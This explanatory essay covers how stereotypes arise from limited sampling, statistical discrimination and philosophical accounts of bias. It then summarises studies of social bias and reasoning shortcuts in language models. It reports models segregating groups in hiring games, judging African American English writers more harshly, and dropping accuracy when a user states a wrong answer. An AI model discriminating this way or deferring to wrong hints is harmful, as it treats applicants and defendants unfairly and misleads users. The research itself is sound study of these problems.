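A person can form a false belief about a group from honest experience alone. Suppose 70% of hires from each of two groups succeed. An employer hires one person from each group and never hires again from a group whose first hire fails.

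| First two hires | Probability | Groups dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% | None |
| One succeeds, one fails | 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% | One |
| Both fail | 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% | Both |

So she has a 42% chance of dropping exactly one group. She goes on hiring from the other and finds, correctly, that about 70% of those hires succeed. Her record for the dropped group stays at one hire and one failure because she never hires from it again. If she dropped a group only when its first two hires both failed, the chance of dropping exactly one would fall to 16%.

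Researchers call this the hot-stove effect, after the cat that gets burned once and then avoids cold stoves too. *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes* (Bai, Fiske and Griffiths, 2022) shows that a false belief can arise even without a bad experience. Its simulated decision-maker starts out expecting each of four groups to help 50% of the time. If the first person from one group helps, the estimate for that group rises to 67%, then to 75% after a second success. The other estimates stay at 50% because the decision-maker hasn't tried those groups. It picks groups in proportion to the chance that each is the best, which is close to the ideal way to collect rewards. It therefore keeps returning to the first group, although all four help 90% of the time.

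People made the same mistake in an online game. They visited an invented city with four groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds they asked one person for help, and they earned a cent if that person helped. Again, all four groups helped 90% of the time. Some participants chose whom to ask. For the rest, the program picked ten people from each group. All the participants then estimated how many times out of 100 each group would help. The table gives the average gap between the estimates for the top-ranked and bottom-ranked groups.

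| Experiment | Chose whom to ask | Met people at random |
|---|---|---|
| First (100 people in these conditions) | 44 points | 17 points |
| Second (1,004 people) | 32 points | 22 points |

Even fair samples would produce some gap, because ranking the groups picks out chance differences. The difference between choosing and not choosing was also much smaller in the larger experiment, though it remained. The second experiment helps to explain this difference. Some participants only watched an earlier player's choices and results, and their gap was 35 points, so the skewed sample was enough to mislead people who had made no choices themselves.

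The game doesn't explain why a whole society would be prejudiced against the same group. In the hiring example, employers who drop one group would be evenly split over which one they drop. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their players formed individual stereotypes rather than shared ones. Gossip could give people a common starting point. When the researchers told players beforehand that one group was wealthy and generous, the players saw even larger differences between groups that were in fact identical.

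### Do language models make the same mistake?

*Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence* (Bai, Griffiths and Fiske, 2025) extended this work to stereotypes about groups' warmth and competence. In its hiring version of the game, players fill vacancies such as doctor, lawyer, childcare aide and janitor. Each vacancy has one applicant from each of the four groups, and every applicant has a 90% chance of succeeding. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave the task to language models and compared them with the human players. Each model played 30 games of 40 rounds under each set of instructions.

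The researchers sorted the jobs into four types and measured how unevenly each group was spread across them. Their stratification index is 0 if a group's hires are spread evenly over all four types, 1 if they are split evenly between two, and 2 if they all fall into one. It is calculated as two minus the entropy, in bits, of each group's distribution across the types, averaged over groups and games. Random hiring scores 0.25 rather than 0 because each group gets only about ten hires, which rarely divide evenly among the types.

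| Decision-maker | Stratification index |
|---|---|
| Random hiring | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, told to reason first | 0.89 |
| Average of the newest models tested | 1.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

People segregated the groups far more than chance would, and the models did so even more than people did. Newer and larger models generally segregated them more than their predecessors. When answering directly, Claude Sonnet 4 scored more than eight times as high as the older Claude 3 Haiku. Wu and colleagues suggest that better models draw more precise inferences from past results. If a Tufa succeeds as a doctor, a capable model is likely to choose another Tufa for the next medical job.

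The groups mostly ended up in different jobs from one game to the next, which suggests that the models were learning from early results rather than repeating associations from their training data. But when Claude Sonnet 4 answered directly, its assignments varied much less between games than the other models' or people's did, so some of its high score may come from a reaction to the groups' names or their order.

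In this game a player loses nothing by segregating the groups, because every choice is equally likely to succeed. When Wu and colleagues cut the success rate to 10%, most models tried more groups and segregated them less. Telling the models to be fair was less effective than rewarding variety with a bonus of 1/(1 + *n*) points for each hire, where *n* was the number of people from that group already hired for that type of job. With the bonus, almost every model spread the groups more evenly than random hiring would, although Gemini still did not. The models are from 2025 or earlier, so the scores may not apply to current ones. But the trend across generations is a good reason not to assume that a more capable model will explore more fairly.

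### What shortcuts do not explain

Some prejudice is hard to explain as a way to save effort. In 1971 Henri Tajfel and colleagues divided schoolboys into groups, supposedly by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. Each boy then divided money between other boys, knowing only which group each belonged to and keeping none for himself. The boys favoured their own group, and many gave it less than they could have to increase its lead over the other group. They had the same information whichever option they chose, so a lack of information can't explain why they gave up money for a wider gap.

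People can also gain from believing something false. Bai and colleagues mention theories that stereotypes are myths that justify a hierarchy, or that they make existing arrangements seem acceptable. An employer who pays one group less has an interest in believing that its members are worth less. The benefit can also be psychological. In *Prejudice as Self-Image Maintenance* (1997), Steven Fein and Steven Spencer told some students that they had done badly on an intelligence test. Those students then rated a job candidate lower if she appeared to be Jewish, and the lower they rated her, the more their self-esteem recovered.

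Giving people better information is a simple but inconclusive way to tell these causes apart. A belief based on too few cases should change when people see more cases, while a belief that serves some other purpose may not. But Cox's participants kept using stereotypes after contrary feedback, although nobody had threatened them and they had nothing obvious to gain. A prejudice that began as a sampling error may become useful or satisfying later, so we can't infer what sustains it now from how it started.

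### Accurate and inaccurate statistical discrimination

Economists speak of statistical discrimination when someone judges an individual partly by the believed average of that person's group because information about the individual is scarce. In a model that goes back to Edmund Phelps (1972), an employer estimates an applicant's ability as

*r* × test score + (1 − *r*) × group average

where *r* is the reliability of the test, between 0 and 1. Suppose *r* is 0.6, and two applicants both score 75. The employer believes that the first applicant's group averages 70 and the second's averages 60. She estimates the first at 73 and the second at 69. If she interviews anyone at 70 or above, only the first gets an interview, although their scores were identical.

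If the group averages really are 70 and 60, this is accurate statistical discrimination, and her estimates are the best she can make from these facts. If both groups average 70, the discrimination is inaccurate, and the second applicant should also have received 73. False beliefs from illusory correlations or from giving up on a group too early lead to inaccurate discrimination. Reading fewer of a group's CVs can make either kind worse.

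An outsider who sees only the rejections cannot tell whether an employer holds a false belief about a group or dislikes it. Aislinn Bohren, Kareem Haggag and colleagues (2019) warn in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* that researchers who assume employers' beliefs are accurate will mistake a false belief for dislike. The difference matters because accurate figures might correct a false belief but would do little about dislike. A belief can also become accurate because people act on it. Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury showed in 1993 that if employers expect a group to be unqualified, its members gain less from training and so have less reason to train. The employers' belief then becomes accurate, even though the groups began with equal ability.

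### Can an accurate belief still be wrong?

In 1995, the Black historian John Hope Franklin was hosting a dinner at his club in Washington when a white woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. If most Black men in the building worked there, her guess that he did too followed a real pattern. The philosopher Tamar Gendler discusses the incident in *On the Epistemic Costs of Implicit Bias* (2011) and argues that people in an unequal society face a conflict between accuracy and fairness. They can ignore such patterns and make worse predictions, or use them and treat people in ways they themselves consider unjust.

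This case may involve less of a conflict than it seems. Franklin pointed out that all the attendants were in uniform, so the woman had overlooked better evidence than his race. Katherine Puddifoot (2017) argues more generally in *Dissolving the Epistemic/Ethical Dilemma over Implicit Bias* that even an accurate stereotype can make people misremember or overlook facts about an individual, so setting it aside will sometimes improve their judgement. The label experiment supports this, since participants mainly remembered traits that fitted the labels. But sometimes there is no better evidence, and then the conflict remains.

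In *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs* (2019), Rima Basu argues that a belief can wrong someone even if nobody acts on it. She considers a waiter who knows that Black diners tip less on average and concludes that a particular Black diner will tip badly. People care what others think of them, not only how others treat them, and Basu thinks the diner has a complaint even if the prediction comes true. One objection is that belief should follow the evidence, whatever the moral consequences. Georgi Gardiner replies in *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment* (2018) that ordinary standards of evidence can explain much of what is wrong with such beliefs. The average supports the claim that a low tip is more likely, but not the claim that this diner will leave one.

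Gardiner's reply works well against the waiter but less well against the employer with the formula. The second applicant loses the interview because the employer estimates 69 instead of 73, even though she never concludes that the applicant will do badly.

In *Beyond Accuracy* (2019), Jessie Munton describes a different fault, in which people know a true statistic but are wrong about where it applies. For example, women at a firm may have sold less than men only because managers gave them the poorer sales territories. The figures are accurate, but a manager would be wrong to use them to predict how women would do in the better territories. An employer can often check for this mistake by asking how the figures came about and whether the same conditions still hold. Munton's objection does not apply to someone who knows exactly where the statistic holds and uses it only there.

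The remaining complaint against that person is about fairness, because an applicant with a good score loses out because of people she may never have met. Better information about her can reduce this unfairness without reducing accuracy. If the employer's test had a reliability of 0.9 instead of 0.6, the estimates for the two applicants who scored 75 would be 74.5 and 73.5, and both would get an interview.

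## How do trained models acquire social bias?

A model can treat two groups differently even if nobody who built it intended that and its code never mentions either group. Johnson illustrates this in *Algorithmic Bias* with a program that predicts whether people are good with computers. The program has a list of people's ages, each labelled "good" or "bad". For each new person, it finds the five people on the list who are closest in age and assigns the label most of them have. If most of the older people on the list are labelled "bad", a new 80-year-old will be too. The program contains no rule about old people, so its bias comes from the list.

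### Who is in the data

Johnson imagines a programmer who collects data at a library on a day when teenagers are teaching residents of an assisted living facility to use social media. Her sample will contain unusually skilled teenagers and unusually unskilled old people. She might also sample fairly but label old people "bad" with computers because she expects them to be. The sample and labels could also both be accurate, because older people really are worse with computers on average, perhaps because they weren't trained at work. Better sampling would correct the unrepresentative library data, but it can't remove a real difference between the groups.

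A group can also be too small to influence the model. Suppose 200 job applicants have a gap in their CVs. 190 of them are local, and 60% of these would do badly in the job. The other ten come from abroad, and most have a gap because they were waiting for a work permit, so only 20% of them would do badly. Overall, 58% of the applicants would do badly, and a model whose only input is the gap rejects them all. It is wrong about 40% of the local applicants and 80% of those from abroad. With 100 applicants from each group, the overall figure would be 40%, and the model would accept everyone.

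Some dialects are very rare in the text that language models learn from. African American English, a dialect spoken by many Black Americans, makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets, according to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026).

### What counts as the outcome

Developers often can't observe what they want to predict, so they use a record of it. If two groups offend at the same rate, but the police detect twice as large a share of the offences in one group, that group's recorded offence rate will be twice as high.

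| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Offenders | 100 | 100 |
| Share detected | 30% | 60% |
| Arrests | 30 | 60 |
| Recorded rate | 3% | 6% |

A model trained on the arrests will learn that group B is twice as risky as group A, although 10% of each group offends. If a court treats anyone with a predicted risk above 5% as high risk, it will label everyone in group B high risk and nobody in group A.

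Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness*, split a gap between two groups' average predictions into three parts:

gap in predictions = gap in true rates + gap in measurement error + gap in estimation error

Measurement error is the recorded rate minus the true rate, which is −7 points for group A and −4 for group B. The true rates are equal, and with enough data the estimation error is close to zero, so the whole three-point gap comes from measurement error. Collecting more arrests won't reduce it, and the model will look accurate when tested on new arrests. Nobody can identify this error from the arrest data alone, because the same figures would arise if the police detected 30% of offences in both groups and group B offended twice as often. Measuring detection rates requires another source, such as a survey of victims.

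A model can also copy biased decisions directly. Johnson recounts that in 1988 an inquiry criticised a program that screened applicants to St George's Hospital Medical School in London. Its author had studied how staff chose applicants and written the program to imitate their choices, and it unfairly rejected women and people with non-European names.

But biased decisions don't always produce a model with the same bias. For example, a judge might see white and Black defendants whose files look identical but whose real chances of missing a court date are 10%, 20% or 30%, in equal numbers within each group. He can tell these risk levels apart by how the defendants behave in court. He releases all the white defendants but only the Black defendants whose risk is 20% or less. Of those released, 20% of the white defendants and 15% of the Black defendants then miss court. A model trained on these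 outcomes will rate Black defendants as safer, although the average risk in both groups is 20%. Rambachan and colleagues report that this reversal can occur when outcomes are known only for people the decision-maker selected and the decision-maker had information that the model lacks. It does not correct the bias in the arrest data, where the recorded outcome is itself wrong.

### Why deleting race or gender is not enough

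Removing group membership from the data can leave much of the gap between groups in place, because other variables act as proxies for it. Suppose the developers of the arrest model remove group membership but keep postcodes. The groups are the same size, 90% of people in the north belong to group A, and 90% of people in the south belong to group B. The police detect each group's offences at the same rate as before, wherever people live. The recorded rate is 3.3% in the north and 5.7% in the south. A model that sees only the postcode will predict an average of 3.54% for group A and 5.46% for group B, so 64% of the original gap remains. Adding other proxies, such as first names or schools, would restore more of it.

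Johnson calls this the Proxy Problem. Training favours whatever predicts the recorded outcome, so when developers remove one predictor, the model relies more on others that carry the same information. Nobody has to choose the proxy or even recognise it. In her computer example, a program without data on people's ages could use their trust in Fox News instead, because the channel's viewers tend to be old.

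Deleting data on where applicants come from can even harm the people it should protect. A model given this data could learn that a gap in a CV is a bad sign for local applicants but means little for applicants from abroad. Without the data, the model would reject applicants with gaps from both groups.

Developers also cannot delete every proxy, because some are relevant to the decision. Johnson considers a philosophy department that removes names from applications and judges candidates by their publications. Women write about 14 to 16% of the papers in philosophy journals but make up about 25% of philosophy faculty, so this standard will tend to disadvantage them. But ignoring publications would discard a reasonable sign of research ability. Johnson concludes that there is no purely algorithmic solution, because an unequal profession has shaped the standards for what counts as an accurate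 judgement of a candidate.

### What training rewards

Developers also choose what the model optimises, and they often choose something convenient. A US health algorithm, for example, predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for how ill they were, which disadvantaged Black patients.

Turning a prediction into a decision also requires choosing how to weigh the two kinds of error. If wrongly detaining a defendant is as bad as wrongly releasing one, a court should detain people whose risk is above 50%. If wrongful detention is four times as bad, the cut-off rises to 80%. Data cannot settle how much worse one error is than the other. In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, Johnson argues that because of choices like this, designing programs that predict reoffending involves values as well as statistics.

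In post-training, people's preferences become part of the objective. Developers often ask raters which of two answers they prefer, and train a second system, a reward model, to predict their choices. They then adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its answers highly. Suppose raters see two equally good answers, one in standard English and one in African American English, and choose the standard one 60% of the time. A model trained only to maximise the score would then use standard English every time, however slight the raters' preference for it. Developers usually limit how far a model may move from its earlier behaviour, which weakens this effect but doesn't reverse it. *Dialect vs Demographics* reports that reward models tend to score African American English lower.

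### When decisions create the next data

Once a model is in use, its decisions can affect the data for the next version. Suppose groups A and B live in separate districts with the same true offence rate of 10%, and each police patrol detects 1% of the offences in its district. With 30 patrols in group A's district and 60 in group B's, the recorded rates will be 3% and 6%. If the police divide their patrols in proportion to these rates, they will send 30 and 60 again, and the false difference will persist. If they instead move ten patrols a year to the district with the higher recorded rate, the recorded rates will be 2% and 7% the next year and 1% and 8% the year after, which will seem to justify each move.

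A hiring model that wrongly rejects a group can keep making the same mistake, because it gets no data on how the people it rejected would have performed. The same can happen to an employer who stops hiring from a group after one bad hire.

### From word associations to dialect prejudice

Even a model that makes no decisions about people can learn stereotypes from text. Psychologists measure stereotyped associations in people with the Implicit Association Test, in which participants sort words by pressing one of two keys. If someone sorts faster when flowers share a key with pleasant words than with unpleasant ones, psychologists infer that the person associates flowers with pleasant things. People who sincerely endorse equality often show stereotyped associations on this test, though researchers still disagree about what it measures.

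Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan looked for the same associations in word embeddings (*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, 2017). These embeddings place each word in a 300-dimensional space, with words that appear in similar contexts close together. In embeddings trained on 840 billion words from the web, women's names were closer to family words than to career words, and names common among African Americans were closer to unpleasant words than other names were. Narayanan concluded in a blog post for CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, that AI trained on human language will inevitably absorb such biases (*Language necessarily contains human biases, and so will machines*).

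In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues tested whether language models judge people by how they write. They gave 12 models tweets in African American English or standard English and asked what the writers were like. Some of the tweets came in pairs that differed only in dialect. In one pair, one tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and the other began "I am so happy". The prompts never mentioned the writers' race.

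Three of the five adjectives that the older models associated most strongly with the dialect were "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". White Americans had also placed these among their top five adjectives for African Americans in studies from 1933 and 1951. The models matched writers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs and, in a hypothetical murder case, chose the death penalty for them more often. Other dialects and garbled text did not produce the same pattern, so a general bias against non-standard English is unlikely to explain it.

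When Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans directly, the answers were much more positive. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were trained with human feedback, gave only positive adjectives when the question mentioned race and only negative ones when the only cue was the dialect. Hofmann and colleagues describe the hidden stereotypes as more negative than any that experiments have recorded in people. That comparison slightly favors people, because the human studies asked them directly what they thought of a group. People who judged the same tweets might also reveal more than they would admit on a questionnaire.

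### Models that pass the direct tests

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, found a similar contrast in eight models. GPT-4 looked almost unbiased on standard tests. Asked which of two people had done something bad, when the story gave no clue, it correctly answered that it couldn't tell 98% of the time. The researchers then asked models to write one of two words, such as "girl" or "boy", next to each item in a list of school subjects. They scored the result as

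share of "girl" items that fit the stereotype + share of "boy" items that fit it − 1

The score is 1 if every choice follows the stereotype, 0 if there is no pattern and −1 if every choice goes against it. In one run, GPT-4 assigned seven subjects each to "girl" and "boy". Five of the "girl" subjects were arts or humanities and five of the "boy" subjects were sciences or mathematics, which gives a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. In another run, it wrote "white" next to all eight positive words and "black" next to all eight negative ones. On average, the models showed bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes.

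Such associations may not matter, since the task forces a choice and a word list harms no one. Bai and colleagues therefore also asked the models to make small decisions, such as whether Julia or Ben should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. The models usually followed the stereotype. When GPT-4 did the word task and then made a decision, a more biased word list predicted a more biased decision. However, the two tasks covered the same stereotypes and came in a single prompt, so GPT-4 may partly have been staying consistent with its previous answer. GPT-4 was less biased when it considered one person at a time. Bai and colleagues warn against comparing the models' scores with human ones, because the human test relies on reaction times.

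Post-training may even make indirect bias worse. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) found that post-trained models often fail to represent race internally when a word such as "black" could refer to either race or colour. When that happens, the safeguards against racist answers probably don't activate.

### Do newer models still show it?

*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) repeated the word task for 15 of the stereotypes, with and without step-by-step reasoning.

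| Models | Bias without reasoning | Bias with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Reasoning clearly helped Claude. It probably helped OpenAI's models too, though GPT-4.1 and o3 differ in other ways. To find out why, Apsel and Jones tested words such as "cause", which is neutral but tends to appear near words for bad things, and found that reasoning didn't weaken those associations. Reasoning therefore seems to apply values from post-training without changing associations in general. The results for Gemini and Llama suggest that this effect depends on how the developer trained the model.

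In *ImplicitBBQ*, Vedula, Anghan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models questions that the models should have declined to answer. In one example, the model reads about two men and is asked which of them has trouble remembering things. The text sometimes says that one man is old and sometimes only that he has wrinkles. Scores range from 0 (no bias towards the stereotype) to 1 (complete bias).

| Models | Group named | Group only hinted at |
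|---|---|---|
| Eight open-weight models (average) | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.12 | 0.09 |

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, did much worse when the text only hinted at the group. Their average score for hints about caste was 0.60. The score combines how often a model answers with how stereotyped its answers are:

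bias = share of questions answered × (2 × share of answers that fit the stereotype − 1)

The open-weight models answered 13% of the questions when the text named the group and 73% when it only hinted at it. Putting these averages into the formula gives a rough estimate that about 70% of their answers fitted the stereotype in both cases. This suggests that naming a group mainly made the models decline to answer and did little to change the answers they gave.

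Dialect prejudice has persisted too. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets on traits such as intelligence and politeness. All three favoured standard English, generally more strongly when they were shown both versions together. The gaps between DeepSeek-V3's ratings of the two versions grew by about half on average. This is worrying for recruitment, where employers compare candidates. In side-by-side comparisons, naming the dialect widened the gaps for two models. This seems to contradict Hofmann and colleagues, but their direct questions named a race, and a model may have learned to respond carefully to "African American" but not to the name of a dialect.

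Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested how ten open-weight models would describe a tenant, neighbour or roommate, measuring how likely each adjective was after the same statement in different kinds of English. Negative adjectives were more likely after African American English and Nigerian Pidgin than after standard American English, but less likely after formal Nigerian English, so the models weren't reacting only to signs that someone was Nigerian. The effects were small, only modestly larger than those from swapping trivial facts, such as whether a person liked red or blue.

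The models also predicted African American English and Pidgin least well, which fits the idea that rare dialects fare worse because the training data contains too little of them, but a comparison of only four kinds of English is weak evidence. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, so they don't show how much of the bias remains in those models.

### Can a system without attitudes be prejudiced?

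A model that gives people lower scores for being foreign presumably doesn't dislike them, but it could still be prejudiced, because prejudice can consist of beliefs alone.

Johnson imagines two people who each help an elderly colleague, Jan, join a Zoom call. One believes that old people are bad with computers. The other sincerely denies it, but her mind works like the program with the list of ages, and she concludes that Jan needs help because Jan resembles older people she has met. Johnson counts both people, and the program, as biased because they all move reliably from a person's age to a stereotyped conclusion, however they reach it. She leaves open whether theories of blame, or evidence that human bias is essentially emotional, might still justify distinguishing human bias from machine bias. Johnson's *Varieties of Bias* (2024) reviews other attempts to find a single category of bias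 that applies across such different contexts.

Other philosophers put more weight on the discriminator's state of mind. Jorge Garcia argued in 1996 that racism is fundamentally ill will or disregard. Benjamin Eidelson (2015) argues that what makes discrimination basically wrong is disrespect, a failure to give someone's standing as a person its proper weight. These views explain why a deliberate snub hurts in a way that a clerical error doesn't. They have more trouble with a firm that replaces a prejudiced recruiter with a model that reproduces her scores exactly, because the same applicants lose even though the ill will is gone. Defenders can reply that managers who know about the scores, or never bother to check them, show disregard. That seems right, but it places the fault with the managers rather than the model. Deborah Hellman (2008) avoids the difficulty by arguing that discrimination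 is wrong when it demeans people, which depends on what an act means in its social setting rather than on anyone's intention.

The experiments give some reason to doubt that language models hold beliefs about groups as people do. After a statement in Nigerian Pidgin, Abdullah and Orji's models were more likely to call a roommate "loud" but also more likely to call the same person "quiet". Someone who believed Pidgin speakers were loud would not do that. For African American English, the probability of the negative word in such pairs usually rose more than that of the other word, which looks more like a stereotype.

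It seems safer, then, to say that these models show social bias and to leave open whether any of them is prejudiced. The answer makes little difference to an applicant who is turned down for a job, and US employment law can apply to neutral practices that exclude a group without good reason, even if nobody meant them to. The answer matters more for blame, because if a model can't be prejudiced, its developers can't shift responsibility onto it, and critics have to ask who chose the arrest records, the raters and the cut-off.

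## Do language models take shortcuts of their own?

People take shortcuts partly because they can't read everything in front of them. A recruiter would need at least three hours to read 200 CVs, whereas GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, could accept roughly that much text in one request. But a model that can accept that much text may still take shortcuts.

Language models may take shortcuts even when they can take in all the information. A model that reads all 200 CVs may still give some of them more weight than others. Models also learn from text that people wrote, including its mistakes. And Gigerenzer and Brighton's contests suggest that ignoring information can improve predictions, so lack of time isn't the only reason to take a shortcut. To find out what models do, researchers have given them the tests that psychologists give to people.

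### Three kinds of answer

In 1979 Kahneman and Tversky asked people to imagine that they had received $1,000 and could choose between another $500 for certain and a 50% chance of another $1,000. Most took the $500. A second group imagined that they had received $2,000 and had to choose between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Most of this group gambled, yet both groups had the same choice between ending up with $1,500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000.

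Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, put this problem and 15 others to 12 language models. They treated each request as a new participant and included both scenarios in it, so that they could compare the same participant's two choices. They asked each question 100 times because a model's answer can vary.

A rational participant who dislikes risk takes the guaranteed amount in both scenarios. The typical human error is to take it in the first and gamble in the second. But a model can also make an error that people seldom make, such as gambling in the first and accepting the guaranteed loss in the second. A researcher who looked only for the human error would wrongly conclude that such a model was unbiased. Bini and colleagues also count gambling both times as a non-human error, which seems harsh, since that choice is consistent for someone who enjoys risk.

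### More rational beliefs, more human preferences

Ten of the 16 questions concern beliefs, such as how much a small sample proves, and the other six concern preferences, such as whether to accept a gamble. For each model, the table gives the number of questions on which most of its answers were of the kind shown.

| Model | Rational about beliefs (of 10) | Human-like about preferences (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
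| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10 | 5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 8 | 4 |
| GPT-4 | 8 | 3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 5 | 3 |

Smaller and older models were less rational on the questions about beliefs. Gemini 1.5 Flash was mostly rational on five of the ten, and Gemini 1.0 Pro on only two. On the questions about preferences the trend reversed, and newer and larger models answered more like humans. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one of the six, the newer but small Claude 3 Haiku to three, and the large Claude 3 Opus to four.

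The same split appeared in a forecasting task. The models predicted the next value in a series from a chart of the previous 40. Each value carried over part of the one before it. People tend to overestimate how much carries over, and so did the smaller models. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro got it about right, but they also overestimated it when forecasting five steps ahead.

It is debatable whether human-like preferences are a fault. An assistant that invests for a cautious client should perhaps share the client's dislike of losses. A choice that changes with the wording is harder to defend, because it doesn't serve any consistent goal.

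The researchers then told the models to think like a rational investor. This raised the share of rational answers by about 4% on preferences and 3% on beliefs, though the gain on beliefs was only weakly significant. On three of the preference questions, longer advice that gave a four-step procedure for calculating the best choice had no reliable effect. Telling the models exactly how the series worked made their short-term forecasts more biased, whereas the same information had made no difference to people.

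### Do a model's probabilities fit together?

Tversky and Kahneman's best-known problem describes a woman called Linda who fits the stereotype of a feminist. Most people think Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. They can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. By the conjunction rule, two things can't be more likely to be true together than either one is alone.

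*Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) used this rule to compare GPT-5 with people. Shortly before the 2020 US presidential election, 553 Americans had estimated how likely Biden and Trump were to win certain states, alone and in combination. GPT-5 answered the same 78 questions 553 times, each time in the role of one participant, such as a 54-year-old woman in Ohio with a bachelor's degree. It broke the conjunction rule in 18.8% of the relevant judgements, compared with 58.5% for people.

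People's errors were also more serious. In 37% of their violations, they rated the combination as more likely than both of its parts, which GPT-5 almost never did. When people estimated the two candidates' chances in a single state, the sum differed from 100% by an average of 25 points, while GPT-5's estimates nearly always added up to 100%.

GPT-5 also broke the matching rule for "either A or B", which can't be less likely than A or B alone, in 18.7% of judgements. Personas that broke one rule more often also broke the other more often, with a correlation of 0.97, while among people the two kinds of error were almost unrelated. Imannezhad and colleagues infer that a single mechanism produces both of GPT-5's errors. It may be simple arithmetic. In probability theory,

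P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

Suppose a model gives Trump a 60% chance of winning Ohio, a 40% chance of winning Michigan and a 45% chance of winning both. This breaks the conjunction rule by five points, because winning both states can't be more likely than winning Michigan. If the model then correctly calculates his chance of winning at least one state from these numbers (60 + 40 − 45), it will get 55%. That is five points too low for the disjunction rule, because winning at least one state can't be less likely than winning Ohio, so the same mistake would be counted twice.

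The comparison probably understates what GPT-5 can do, because the researchers imitated human conditions by telling it to give its first impression and letting it see only its seven previous answers. The comparison could also overstate its ability, because GPT-5 had read about the election, although the researchers told it to answer as if the result were unknown. But it rated Trump more likely than Biden to win Georgia, which Biden won, so it wasn't simply repeating the result.

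Other models have done even better on this rule. In *OptimismBench* (2026), violation rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Sonnet to 8.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku. The same project tested whether a model's estimate moves in the right direction as the evidence gets stronger. It moved the wrong way in about 30% to 47% of cases across the ten languages tested. Models may have learned to avoid one famous error without learning to handle probabilities consistently.

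Departing from human judgement isn't always an improvement either. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) gave problems to more than 20 models and a group of people. In each problem, two causes could produce the same effect, as when either a burglar or an earthquake can set off an alarm. Most models followed the stated causes more strictly than people did. People seemed to allow for causes that the problem hadn't mentioned, which is often wise in real life, though it is a mistake in a puzzle.

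### Recognising a question instead of working it out

A famous reasoning test is less informative when the participant has already read about it. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) examined a decision model called Jev, which had to say whether a person was more likely to have a certain job or to have that job and belong to an activist group. All 500 of Jev's answers were correct on the original version of the problem, and all 500 were wrong on an edited version. If Jev had been applying the conjunction rule, which says that two things together can't be more likely than either one alone, the edit should not have affected its accuracy.

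Matching a question to a remembered one is a shortcut, because it uses only the features that make the question look familiar. Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) studied this in *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?* They tested eight models (Grok 4, GLM 5, Gemini 3.1, Kimi 2.5, Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek V3.2, ChatGPT 5.4 and Qwen 3.5), each with and without step-by-step reasoning. Average accuracy was 0.96 on 50 standard exercises from a university textbook. It was 0.59 on 20 problems with counterintuitive answers, although many of these needed only elementary probability. ChatGPT 5.4 with reasoning scored highest on those problems, at 0.84.

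The models solved almost all the well-known paradoxes in their usual wording. When the researchers kept the mathematics but changed the story, performance fell by more than 20% on average. Some of the stronger models recognised the original problem anyway, so the fall might have been larger if the new stories had hidden it better.

An altered version of the Monty Hall problem shows how a familiar story can mislead. In the original, a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping for the car behind one of them. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a sheep. The contestant should switch to the remaining door, which wins two times in three. In the altered version, one of the two sheep is secretly worth a fortune, and the contestant wants that sheep instead of the car. The host, who can't tell the sheep apart, chooses at random among the other doors that hide a sheep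 and reveals the ordinary one.

Imagine 600 such games, with each first choice equally common.

| First choice | Games | Host reveals the ordinary sheep |
|---|---|---|
| Valuable sheep | 200 | 200 |
| Ordinary sheep | 200 | 0 |
| Car | 200 | 100 |

The host reveals the ordinary sheep in 300 games, and in 200 of those the contestant already has the valuable one. The contestant therefore does better by not switching. Several models gave the classic answer, which is to switch.

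Misleading hints also reduced accuracy. When Avena and colleagues added a wrong answer to the question as the user's opinion, performance fell by 11%. It fell by 7% when they added their own faulty argument for that answer, and by 34% when the argument came from another model's wrong answer. A 34% fall would take a model from the average score of 0.59 to about 0.39. Every configuration lost accuracy, and reasoning gave no clear protection. This is a problem for firms that have one model check another's work, since a model's mistakes may be unusually persuasive to other models.

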